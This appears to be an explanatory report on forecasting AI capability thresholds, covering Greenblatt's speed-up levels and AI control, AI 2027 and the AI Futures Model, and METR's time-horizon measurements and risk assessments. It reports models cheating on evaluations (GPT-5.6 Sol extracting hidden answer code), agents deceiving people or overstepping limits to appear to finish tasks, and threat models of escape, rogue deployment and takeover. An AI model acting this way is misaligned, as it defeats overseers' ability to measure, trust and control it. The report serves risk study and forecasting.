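Greenblatt doesn't say which level is transformatively useful. His labour factor measures help with making AI more powerful, and he expects it to carry over to other research only if that research is done on computers, is as measurable as AI research, and gets as much attention in the AI's training. Alignment research probably fails the last two conditions. Carlsmith worries that nobody can measure conceptual work, and companies have stronger commercial reasons to train AI for their main business than for alignment research. A 10x AI might therefore speed up safety research by much less than ten times.

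Greenblatt's own attempts to automate safety research are consistent with this. By early 2026, using software he had written to coordinate many AI agents, he could get AI to do fairly large pieces of straightforward projects, each of which would take an unaided human between a day and a few weeks. The biggest obstacle was the agents' poor judgement. They made somewhat bad choices or rated something as good when it wasn't, and he often compensated by having them do much more work of lower value.

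He came closer to naming levels for both usefulness and danger in a discussion of AI control, the effort to get useful work out of AI safely even if it is trying to undermine its developers. The discussion took place under a post by Mark Xu, an alignment researcher who was urging others in his field to consider working on control. Oliver Habryka objected that the hard part was working out how controlled AI could bring about a worldwide halt to AI development or solve the hardest alignment problems. Someone then asked Buck Shlegeris whether he or Greenblatt had described how capable such an AI would need to be. The answer is almost certainly Greenblatt's, since its writer speaks for the pair and refers to Shlegeris in the third person. It describes three kinds of AI that might matter:

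1. AI about as smart as a decent software engineer, which speeds up research and development tenfold and would speed it up more if people weren't holding it back.
2. AI that beats top human scientists at nearly everything, perhaps while being somewhat less smart and making up for it in other ways.
3. AI slightly smarter than any human.

The first kind of AI is close to the 10x AI and the second is close to TEDAI. According to the reply, control is probably failing by the time AI reaches the third kind, unless control is quite easy or developers do it very well. Most of the useful work of controlled AI therefore falls between the 10x AI and TEDAI.

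Wei Dai, another participant, doubted that AI in this range would do much for alignment if it was controlled but not aligned. He argued that it could solve the parts that people can check, but that the confusing philosophical parts would still delay the whole effort. He expected that people would probably use it to control the next, stronger AI, and that the arrangement would become more fragile each time. In a long reply, apparently also by Greenblatt, the writer argued that much helpful research has no such obstacle. The writer also proposed the limited goal of building AI that dominates top experts, including philosophers, and is trustworthy enough for people to let it decide how to handle the risks from later systems. The writer thought it difficult but not impossible to become 95 percent confident of success through experiments and huge amounts of AI labour, and believed that such work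 might cut the risk to a quarter even without that confidence.

If Dai is right, the 10x AI is useful mainly for making more capable AI, so the lower threshold moves up towards TEDAI or beyond. But if Greenblatt is right, the 10x AI could already do much of the work needed to make a TEDAI safe.

However, control fails at a later point than the upper threshold, because developers need control when the AI might already be able to do great harm without it. Greenblatt guessed in 2024 that even a 3x AI might call for the fourth of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, a series of increasingly strict precautions, because of what it could do in biology or hacking. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that AI takeover becomes quite plausible soon after AI automates a whole AI company, a stage he expects to come before TEDAI. By then AI would be writing so much of the company's code, so quickly, that it could run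 copies of itself unmonitored or tamper with the training of its successors. On his account, the AI that developers would most like to use for alignment work may already be capable of taking over, and they could use it safely only if control worked or they had good reason to trust it.

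## Where do the milestones of AI 2027 and its later model fall?

Greenblatt's levels rate an AI by how much it speeds up a company's staff, while the AI Futures Project asks which of the company's jobs AI could take over and tries to forecast when. The project began with a story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), in which the AI systems of an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, automate its research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Co-author and forecaster Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that nobody else had written a concrete scenario of this kind and that the group wanted one it believed was realistic.

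*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, defines four milestones. The first, the superhuman coder (SC), is an AI that can do the coding work of the company's best engineer. With 5 percent of its computing power, the company must be able to run thirty times as many copies as it has human researchers, each finishing tasks thirty times as fast as that engineer. People still choose which experiments to run. The second, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), also makes those choices and must be just as fast and numerous.

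The other two milestones are above the human range. The company's best researcher is better than its median one by some factor, and a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is better than the best by the square of that factor. If the best researcher is four times as good as the median one, a SIAR is sixteen times as good as the best. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) passes a similar test at every intellectual task.

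The speed-ups in the following table apply only to software progress, meaning better algorithms. The last column gives Kokotajlo and Lifland's median guess at how long people would need to reach the next milestone without AI help or extra computing power.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Software speed-up | Human-only years to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | March 2027 | 5 | 4, with a 15 percent chance of 0 |
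| SAR | August 2027 | 25 | 19 |
| SIAR | November 2027 | 250 | 95 |
| ASI | December 2027 | 2,000 | |

The SC's fivefold speed-up is much smaller than the gain in coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding goes about a hundred times faster, but experiments still take time to run and people still have to think about the results. Most of the gain comes from using the chips better. For example, the company can put nearly all of them behind its best project, because the next experiment is ready soon after the last one ends. Fast coders can also check experiments for bugs before running them. Their guesses for the separate gains multiply to 5.8, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5.

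The forecasters based their speed-up estimate for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) on small, informal surveys of AI researchers. If everyone at the company worked 30 times faster with the same chips, progress might be 7 times as fast. Having 30 times as many workers multiplies that by 3, and raising everyone to the level of the best multiplies it by 2.5. The forecasters then cut the total by about half, to 26, because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. They also tried listing the separate gains, as they did for the superhuman coder (SC), but set aside the result of 417 because it felt too high. The order of the milestones is therefore much better supported than the sizes of the speed-ups.

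Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of AI progress to algorithms. On that assumption, an SC would make overall progress about 3 times as fast and a SAR about 13 times. Greenblatt guessed that his 10x AI would make it 3.2 times as fast and TEDAI perhaps 15 times. The SC and the 10x AI would therefore speed up progress about equally. A SAR would speed it up almost as much as TEDAI, but would not come close to TEDAI in general ability.

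### Taking over the research, and being able to escape

When OpenBrain reaches the SC in March 2027, its best human scientists still direct the work, each managing a large team of AI agents. By the middle of the year, between the SC and the SAR, AI does most of the company's research and development, and algorithms improve ten times as fast as they would without it. The SAR arrives in August as a model named Agent-4, and from then on AI does all the work.

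The ability to escape comes earlier in *AI 2027*, two months before the SC. In January, OpenBrain is training Agent-2, which is almost as good as top human experts at designing and carrying out experiments but has only the research taste of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile. It triples the pace of algorithmic progress. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 got out, it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. Nobody knows how well it would keep this up over several weeks, or whether it would want to. In February, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, so OpenBrain loses exclusive control of it even without an escape. The previous model, Agent-1, makes algorithmic progress only 50 percent faster, yet it could already give substantial help to terrorists designing a biological weapon.

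In the scenario, AI poses serious dangers at speed-ups of 1.5 and 3, while AI that needs no human researchers comes at 25. *AI 2027* gives no argument for placing the dangers at those points, and an AI that can survive on hacked servers may still be far from able to defeat humanity. But the order is awkward for anyone who hopes that useful AI will come before dangerous AI. One of the forecasters, replying to a reader of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), sees a decent chance of a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher that is honest and not scheming. He hopes that such AIs could solve the rest of the problem fast enough. An AI like that would be close to the SAR in capability and well above Agent-2.

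### What the later model changed

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its old forecasts with the AI Futures Model, and the SC with the automated coder (AC). If a present-day AI project removed all its human coders and spent 5 percent of its computing power on ACs, it would progress as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. ACs therefore only have to match the human coding staff, and don't need the thirtyfold speed and thirtyfold numbers of an SC. One author calls the AC "a somewhat weaker milestone" and thinks it more appropriate. In 2026 the group began to put the test more simply, as whether the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is Cotra's idea of parity, applied to coding instead of all AI research.

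The December 2025 definition of the SAR is also easier to meet than the April 2025 one. The SAR must now give a project the research taste it would have if all its human researchers were as good as the best one, using 1 percent of the project's computing power. It must also qualify as an AC, but it no longer has to meet the thirtyfold requirements.

The group now measures the SIAR's skill in standard deviations. If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, a SIAR is nine above. No human population is large enough to contain anyone that far above the median, so the group imagines drawing researchers from endless parallel Earths.

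The new model also has a milestone for general ability that AI 2027 lacked, called TED-AI. A TED-AI could fully automate 95 percent of the remote jobs in the United States if it had three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. It only has to be able to do any tenth of these jobs at the same time, using half of the country's AI computing power. An ASI must be twice as far above the best human at these jobs as the best human is above the median professional. The AI Futures Project warns that it translates skill at AI research into general ability only very roughly, so its dates for TED-AI and ASI are less certain than those for the AC.

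### From automated coding to superintelligence

The model has three stages, the first of which ends when an AC arrives. To estimate how much effective compute an AC requires, the forecasters extend METR's trend in time horizons until it reaches the task length they guess an AC would need. They then estimate when a leading company will have that much compute, allowing for slower growth in chips and staff, which would delay the AC, and for AI's growing help with research, which would speed it up.

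They also expect the time-horizon trend to bend upwards by itself. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. They therefore prefer a curve on which each doubling is easier than the last. When Kokotajlo tried steady doubling with his other settings unchanged, the AC arrived in 2034, five years later than on his preferred curve. With the faster doubling time seen in recent models, about four months, it arrived in 2030.

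In the second stage, AI acquires the research taste of a SAR. How long this takes depends on three things:

- how much automated coding speeds up research when computing power for experiments is scarce;
- how good the AI's taste already is when it becomes an AC;
- how quickly that taste improves.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' taste on tasks with checkable answers. If these results hold up, a SAR might follow an AC quickly. But this skill may not carry over to open-ended questions, where Kirgis and colleagues found that the earlier Opus 4.8 judged its own experiments badly.

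In the third stage AI does all the research, and it may improve itself faster and faster. Better AI has better taste, which speeds up the next improvement, but each improvement also uses up some of the easier ideas. Suppose that every doubling of software efficiency improves AI's research taste by *m* doublings and makes further progress harder by *β* doublings. With no extra computing power or coding, each doubling of research speed then takes *b* times as long as the last:

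b = 2^(β/m − 1)

Doublings get faster when taste improves more quickly than ideas get harder to find, which means *m* is larger than *β* and *b* is below 1. With Lifland's median settings, *β* is 0.315 and *m* is 0.248. That gives a *b* of 1.2, so progress from better taste alone slows down. If the first doubling took ten months, the second would take twelve and the third more than fourteen. In AI 2027, *b* was about 0.7, so doublings would take ten months, then seven, then five, and keep getting shorter until the AI approached whatever limits intelligence has.

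Taste is very uncertain, so the median doesn't show the full range of outcomes. With Lifland's settings, successive doublings get faster in 38 percent of the model's simulations, and in 17 percent they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027. AI can also become superintelligent without this feedback, because companies keep buying chips. In some simulations, though, the explosion fizzles out, and AI can't become superintelligent until more computing power is available.

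### A short time can cover a long distance

With Lifland's settings, the December 2025 model gave a 26 percent chance that ASI arrives within one year of an AC, and 43 percent within three years. Lifland's own estimates were 30 and 60 percent. He raised the three-year figure so much because the model leaves out AI that designs and makes better chips or automates the wider economy, which could matter within three years. Companies with vast amounts of AI labour might also move to research that needs fewer experiments. Kokotajlo also shifted his forecast towards faster takeoffs. In August 2026 the group revised the model so that it forecasts somewhat slower takeoffs, because better algorithms don't help until a company has trained a new AI with them.

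The 2025 takeoff forecast gives a median of about one year from superhuman coder (SC) to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Without AI help, people using the same chips would need roughly 4 + 19 + 95 = 118 years for the three steps involved. That total is crude because it adds medians, and the 80 percent range for the last step alone runs from 2.4 years to a million. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation, AI completes the last step in about two months because software research is by then hundreds of times faster.

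AI would advance by something like a century of research during such a year, and a safety method that worked at the start might be useless by the end. Safety researchers would get a century's work done in that year only if AI sped up their research just as much.

### Why the dates moved

The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. For this comparison the group used the SC in both models. With Lifland's median settings, the old model gave January 2027 if time horizons grew ever faster, or September 2028 if they doubled steadily, and the new one gave December 2031. Taking the longer gap, the AI Futures Project traced the five years to four changes:

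| Change to the model | Delay to the SC |
|---|---|
| AI short of an SC speeds up research less | About 2 years |
| Chips and research staff grow more slowly | About 1 year |
| Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour | About 1 year |
| New settings, mostly for the growth of time horizons | About 1 year |

The two-year item corrects two errors. The old model implicitly assumed that if AI doubled the pace of software research, the pace would stay doubled forever, although ideas get harder to find. It also overestimated how much AIs between today's level and the SC would speed up research, partly because of a bug. Most of the delay therefore comes from better modelling, and relatively little from AI progressing less than expected. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) was one source of Lifland's estimates, but he had set his own median for the SC at 2030, later than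 the models' 2027 and 2028, in case the models were wrong.

Several newspapers reported the new model as a retreat from a prediction of doom in 2027. The AI Futures Project objected in its January 2026 clarification that it had never been confident of that year. The articles compared the year it once thought most likely with the median of a new forecast, and a median can be much later than the most likely year. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was already 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

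The next revision, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), instead moved both forecasters' dates about a year and a half earlier. The April dates for TED-AI in this table are the January dates minus that shift.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo, AC | Lifland, AC | Kokotajlo, TED-AI | Lifland, TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early to mid-2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
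| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

New evidence mattered more in this update. METR had revised its measurements, and newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6, continued the fast trend that began in 2024. The forecasters cut their estimates of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Coding agents had also become much more useful and popular. Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the task length he thinks an AC needs from three years to one. He kept the same definition of an AC but now thought a less capable AI could meet it.

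### METR's simpler model

Two months before that revision, Thomas Kwa of METR had published an alternative. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* keeps the basic idea of the AI Futures Model but has 8 adjustable settings instead of 33. Its central quantity is *f*, the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remainder, so if AI does half of the tasks, the same staff can get through twice as much research, and if it does 99 percent they can get through a hundred times as much. Software efficiency, *S*, then improves at the rate

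(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

Here *L* is human labour and *C* is computing power. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set how strongly progress responds to each, and *β* again measures how much harder progress becomes. As effective compute grows, *f* rises along an S-shaped curve towards 100 percent but never reaches it.

Kwa guessed that *f* was between 25 and 50 percent in January 2026. In the median simulation, it passes 99 percent in 2032. This is not quite an AC or a SAR, because people still do the last 1 percent and the model doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill. Kwa chose cautious assumptions, ruling out full automation and time horizons that grow ever faster. Even so, in most simulations AI research produces 300 to 3,000 times as much by 2035, which Kwa calls "clearly transformative AI". If that is right, AI could transform research without fully automating even the coding.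 But Kwa built the model from educated guesses in about 15 hours, and doubts that anyone can test it on past data because AI automated so little research before 2025.

Kwa's main criticism of the AI Futures Model is about its "doubling difficulty growth factor", which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. Changing this setting alone can move the forecast date for the AC from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the setting precisely, and thinks that more direct measures would narrow the range. He favours uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work.

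The forecasters were at first doubtful, because there was so little good evidence about uplift or how it was growing, but by August 2026 they were largely persuaded. They conceded that disagreement about the time-horizon curve could lead to vastly different forecasts, and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an AC. They now forecast the AC in three ways, using time horizons, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, and give uplift the most weight.

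In the simple version of the uplift method, the forecasters extrapolate the uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo estimates that AI doubles the speed of coding at the leading companies, that the uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an AC corresponds to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the AC in about May 2028. If an AC required an uplift of 32, the median in the full model, it would arrive less than four months later. The present uplift affects the date more. If it is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the AC arrives in the spring of 2030. That range is much smaller than two decades, but it assumes that the doubling time stays the same.

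All three methods give similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the settings for all three, which weakens the agreement as evidence. They tried to choose the settings before looking at the results, but they admit that they may have leaned towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift settings. Kokotajlo also compared events with the AI 2027 scenario and thinks the world is moving at about 75 percent of its speed, which on its own would put an AC in mid-2027.

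The August dates were slightly earlier than those of April. A reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noted that Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was now less than two and a half years away, which means early 2029 at the latest. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gave the AC a 60 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. The forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Earlier forecasts left this unclear, so part of any change between them may come from the clarified assumption rather than from a change in the forecasters' views. When a reader asked whether OpenAI's new Astra model had affected the forecast, an author said no, because the forecast already accounts for more powerful AIs arriving every few months.

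The same reader was struck that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not converged, although both expect the milestones soon, and one of the forecasters admitted that this was causing him "angst". The AI Futures Project attributes much of their disagreement about the AC to intuition. Kokotajlo thinks coding agents are improving fast enough to lead to an AC in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland thinks progress is slower. Their main disagreement about what happens after the AC is how quickly AI's research taste will improve.

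## Can the thresholds be stated as the length of task an AI completes?

A threshold stated as a task length can be compared directly with test results from real models. Kokotajlo has named a length that he thinks an automated coder would need, and METR has named one below which it thinks AI takeover is unlikely. Both use METR's time horizon, so their meaning depends on how METR measures it.

### From timed people to a curve

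METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks in the current set, the longest taking about 30 hours. Typically about four people attempt each task, but METR had no usable times for 29 percent of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

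An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. METR checks the attempts for cheating, counts any that cheated as failures, and fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(task length)

Here *p* is the probability of success, *a* reflects the model's capability, and *b* sets how steeply that probability falls each time the task length doubles. At the 50 percent horizon the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b). At 80 percent the odds are four to one and the left side is 1.39, which shortens the horizon by a factor of 2^(1.39/b).

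The two readings can rank models differently. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model released in the same month, had a much shorter 50 percent horizon, at 2 hours 42 minutes, but a slightly longer 80 percent horizon, at about 30 minutes. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa cautions that the two readings are not fully independent. The same two numbers, *a* and *b*, are used to describe both short and long tasks, so a model that improves only on long tasks can end up with a lower 80 percent horizon.

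Models also tend to succeed or fail consistently on individual tasks near their 50 percent horizon, rather than having an even chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all models, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts at a task all ended the same way in 83 percent of cases, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if attempts were independent. A company therefore can't rely on repeated runs to complete a long task.

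METR's horizon and Ngo's t-AGI scale cover different tasks and compare the AI with different people. A one-hour AGI must beat experts at most intellectual tasks of that length, but a one-hour horizon requires only that the AI pass half of a set of mostly software tasks. Horizons in some other fields are many times shorter. METR's human testers are also new to each task, as a new employee or a freelancer would be, so someone who already knew the code would often need less time. Greenblatt's guesses of four hours and two days for his 3x and 10x AI are on the t-AGI scale, so they do not correspond to the same lengths on METR's chart.

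### The 20-hour judgement

METR used the time horizon to assess danger in its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It focused on two developments that it regards as precursors to a significant risk of AI takeover. In the first, AI makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without it, or otherwise sets off an intelligence explosion. The second is rogue replication, in which AI can acquire and keep the resources it needs to run independently of people, and can avoid being shut down. If AI can do neither, METR thinks the risk of takeover is probably low, although AI might also contribute to a takeover by sabotaging the company that runs it.

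The first precursor is close to Greenblatt's 10x AI, the first of three kinds of AI that he and Shlegeris thought might matter for safety work. METR's warning sign is therefore at about the level of capability where others hope AI becomes useful.

METR wanted to know whether OpenAI could reach either precursor within six months, so it resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible values for the model's horizon and for the growth rate of OpenAI's models. It started the projected growth 60 days early, because OpenAI might already have had an equally capable model in house by then. Only 2.5 percent of the projections put the horizon for April 2026 above 13 hours 25 minutes. Most other ways of projecting the trend also stayed below 20 hours, so METR asked whether a model with a 20-hour horizon would be capable enough for either precursor.

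It judged that such a model would not. The model would fail at least half of the tasks that take an engineer more than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it. METR expected the 80 percent horizon to be about 5 hours, a quarter as long, so the model would also fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks. Agents had also generally done worse in messy real settings than on METR's tests. Some could solve many hour-long coding problems but made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

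This unreliability matters for the first precursor because people who work ten times faster with AI can spend only a tenth of the original time on each piece of work. METR thinks reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. A tenfold gain would therefore require AI to do nearly all the engineering with very little checking, but a model that fails this often needs checking. Rogue replication also requires reliability, because the AI would have to carry out complex operations while police and fraud investigators tried to stop it.

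This is a good argument that a 20-hour horizon was not enough for either precursor in 2025, but it sets only a minimum. METR did not estimate the length at which danger begins, which could be 40 hours or 2,000. Much of the argument depends on the gap METR had observed between test results and real work in agents from 2025 and earlier. If later agents are more reliable outside the tests, a 20-hour horizon will indicate more real-world capability than it did then.

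METR had little direct evidence about tasks this long. It ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on two tasks (a stargazing guide and a text-based adventure game) that it thought would take a programmer over 20 hours. The model failed all five attempts at each. The assessment also relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified, including confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour limit.

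Three months earlier, METR's report on GPT-5 had defined its safety margin by capability instead of time. It found that "incremental development", meaning an improvement no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, was very unlikely to lead to either precursor. METR then decided that future assessments should cover a period of time or an increase in computing power, because a margin defined by capability partly assumes the forecast's conclusion that capability will stay within safe limits.

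### What the models of 2026 scored

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours. That is more than the 13 hours 25 minutes that METR had projected as the worst case for April. But the projection was for OpenAI's models, and METR had changed its tasks since then. The new set, which METR (2026) introduced in January, raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent and Opus 4.5's by 11 percent, but lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4. The same increases would raise the old worst case to between 15 and 21 hours, so the Mythos result may not have exceeded it. They would also move the 20-hour line to between 22 and 31 hours, though METR has not published such a conversion.

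The next result was even harder to interpret because the estimated horizon depends on how METR treats attempts in which the model cheated. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
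|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the runs in which Sol cheated left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The choice of how to count cheating had mattered much less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where counting it as success raised the horizon only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

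METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development, but it relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Full automation also requires more capability than a tenfold speed-up, so this conclusion doesn't settle whether Sol has reached the first precursor.

These results can't show whether any model has passed 20 hours, since METR warns on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The problem was already visible when METR set the 20-hour threshold. To find out how long a horizon its earlier tasks could measure, METR had combined the best result that any agent achieved on each task into one imaginary agent. This agent had a horizon of only about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes after METR removed seven tasks it had found to be faulty. Greenblatt had also suggested, in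 Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), that the tasks might not measure horizons well beyond about 8 hours.

According to Nguyen and Fithian, writing in October 2026, METR's chart ends with Mythos. METR has since proposed other ways to assess the risk of losing control of AI, none of which yields a task length. It wants to study incidents inside AI companies and examine whether training might be hiding evidence of worse misalignment. It would also ask whether a company's agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities.

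### From three hours to a month or a year

Two convenient lengths to try for the lower threshold are a working month (167 hours) and a working year (about 2,000 hours). METR used the month as a milestone in its original forecast, and the year is Kokotajlo's current guess at the 80 percent horizon that an automated coder needs.

Suppose that the best model had an 80 percent horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026. That is about a fifth of Mythos's 16 hours, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's two readings differed by a similar factor. The number of doublings needed to reach a working month is then

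log₂(167 / 3.1) = 5.8

The next table does the same for longer tasks, then multiplies by each of three doubling times. These are 89 days, METR's estimate for the trend since 2024 on its new tasks; four months, Kokotajlo's estimate of the present pace; and seven months, METR's original long-run trend.

| Required 80 percent horizon | Doublings | Months at 89 days each | Months at 4 months each | Months at 7 months each |
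|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month (167 hours) | 5.8 | 17 | 23 | 40 |
| 1 working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | 27 | 37 | 65 |
| 3 working years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | 32 | 44 | 76 |
| 100 working years (200,000 hours) | 16.0 | 47 | 64 | 112 |

At one doubling every four months, AI would reach the one-month horizon around April 2028 and the one-year horizon around June 2029. These dates also depend on the starting value. In a LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, a reader used nearly the same doubling time, 125 days, but extrapolated from the trend in METR's data up to Claude Opus 4.6. The reader got February 2029 for the one-month horizon, ten months later than the date above.

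When Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one, he removed 1.6 doublings, which moves the date by only a little over six months at his pace of one doubling every four months. Slowing the doubling time to seven months, with the requirement fixed at one year, would add 28 months. But Kokotajlo had earlier wondered whether one month would be enough or whether an automated coder might need 100 years, a range of about ten doublings, or nearly three and a half years at the four-month pace.

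His own median for the automated coder, mid-2028, is about a year earlier than this calculation suggests, because he expects each doubling to be easier than the last and AI to speed up the research. The task length he requires depends partly on the first expectation, so his one-year requirement cannot simply be applied to someone else's curve. In the AI Futures Project's description of its model, he explains that if he assumed steady doubling instead, he would have to change what he means by a horizon, which leaves the right requirement "kinda up in the air".

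METR's 20 hours and Kokotajlo's one year also refer to different success rates. By METR's factor of four, a 20-hour horizon at 50 percent is about 5 hours at 80 percent. Kokotajlo's requirement is 400 times as long, or 8.6 doublings, which would take almost three years at his pace. METR said only that a 20-hour horizon was not enough for its two precursors, and did not address horizons between that and a year, so the gap does not show that AI becomes dangerous three years before it can replace a company's coders. Rogue replication would come before the automated coder if it requires a 500-hour horizon at 80 percent, but after it if it requires 5,000 hours.

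The automated coder is not necessarily transformatively useful either. A software horizon mostly reflects the kind of engineering that Kirgis and colleagues' agents handled well. Those agents failed because of poor research judgement, and even a very long software horizon might not show that a model had overcome this weakness.

### Beyond the longest tasks

All of these calculations assume that a doubling means roughly the same thing everywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing METR's straight line with a flexible curve. They found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve and METR's nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the finding does little to change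 the latest estimates, but it matters more for extrapolation. Because the data include no tasks longer than about 30 hours, nobody knows how quickly difficulty rises beyond that length. If month-long tasks are only slightly harder for AI than week-long ones, a model could go from one horizon to the other with a small improvement.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to build, and people have to spend weeks completing them. Kokotajlo fears that METR will have largely given up on measuring horizons by 2027, just when it would be most useful to know whether they are rising fast. According to Kwa's note, most of the longer tasks already lack timed human attempts, and the estimates are imprecise even where METR has data. METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at under five hours, but the confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which includes METR's 20-hour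 threshold.

The tasks are also tidier than most work, since each comes with complete instructions and a program that checks the answer. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes giving an agent some real software tasks from METR's productivity study. The agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a human review. Work that is hard to check, or where mistakes have serious consequences, may need a success rate of 98 percent or more before it is worth automating. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths, far more than METR has.

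For very long tasks, it is unclear what the AI should have to do. Most human projects that last for months involve other people, while METR's tasks involve working alone. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon means that an AI could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job without feedback. He thinks there is no right answer, because none of METR's tasks include a conversation with a person. The easier test, with feedback, may be enough for the usefulness threshold, because an AI that helps with alignment research can ask its supervisors when it gets stuck. An escaped AI has no supervisors, so its horizon without help is what matters for rogue replication.

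## What must an AI be able to do before it could cause a catastrophe?

METR's 20-hour judgement was only that some models were too weak to be dangerous. Estimating where danger begins requires specifying the abilities an AI would need and how hard people would try to stop it, because an AI that could outwit an inattentive company might fail against an alert one. Researchers and evaluators outside the AI companies have made several attempts at this. They assume different amounts of resistance and define catastrophe differently, from ten billion dollars of damage to the permanent end of human control.

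### Running without permission

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It deals with one possible step towards a catastrophe, a "rogue deployment", which is a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and to private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR then considered whether the agents had the means to start a rogue deployment, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed despite the company's safeguards.

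METR grades rogue deployments by how much opposition they could survive. The grades range from minimal, where the deployment only has to get started, to highly robust, where it could stay hidden at significant scale while the AI company was actively investigating, or keep running while the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR concluded that the agents from February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

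The agents' uneven abilities explain this verdict. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided they could easily check their progress, as they can when rebuilding an existing program. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or the ability to model adversaries. An agent hiding from investigators needs all three, and it cannot use a test score to check whether they have noticed. Kirgis and colleagues found a similar pattern in research.

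On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

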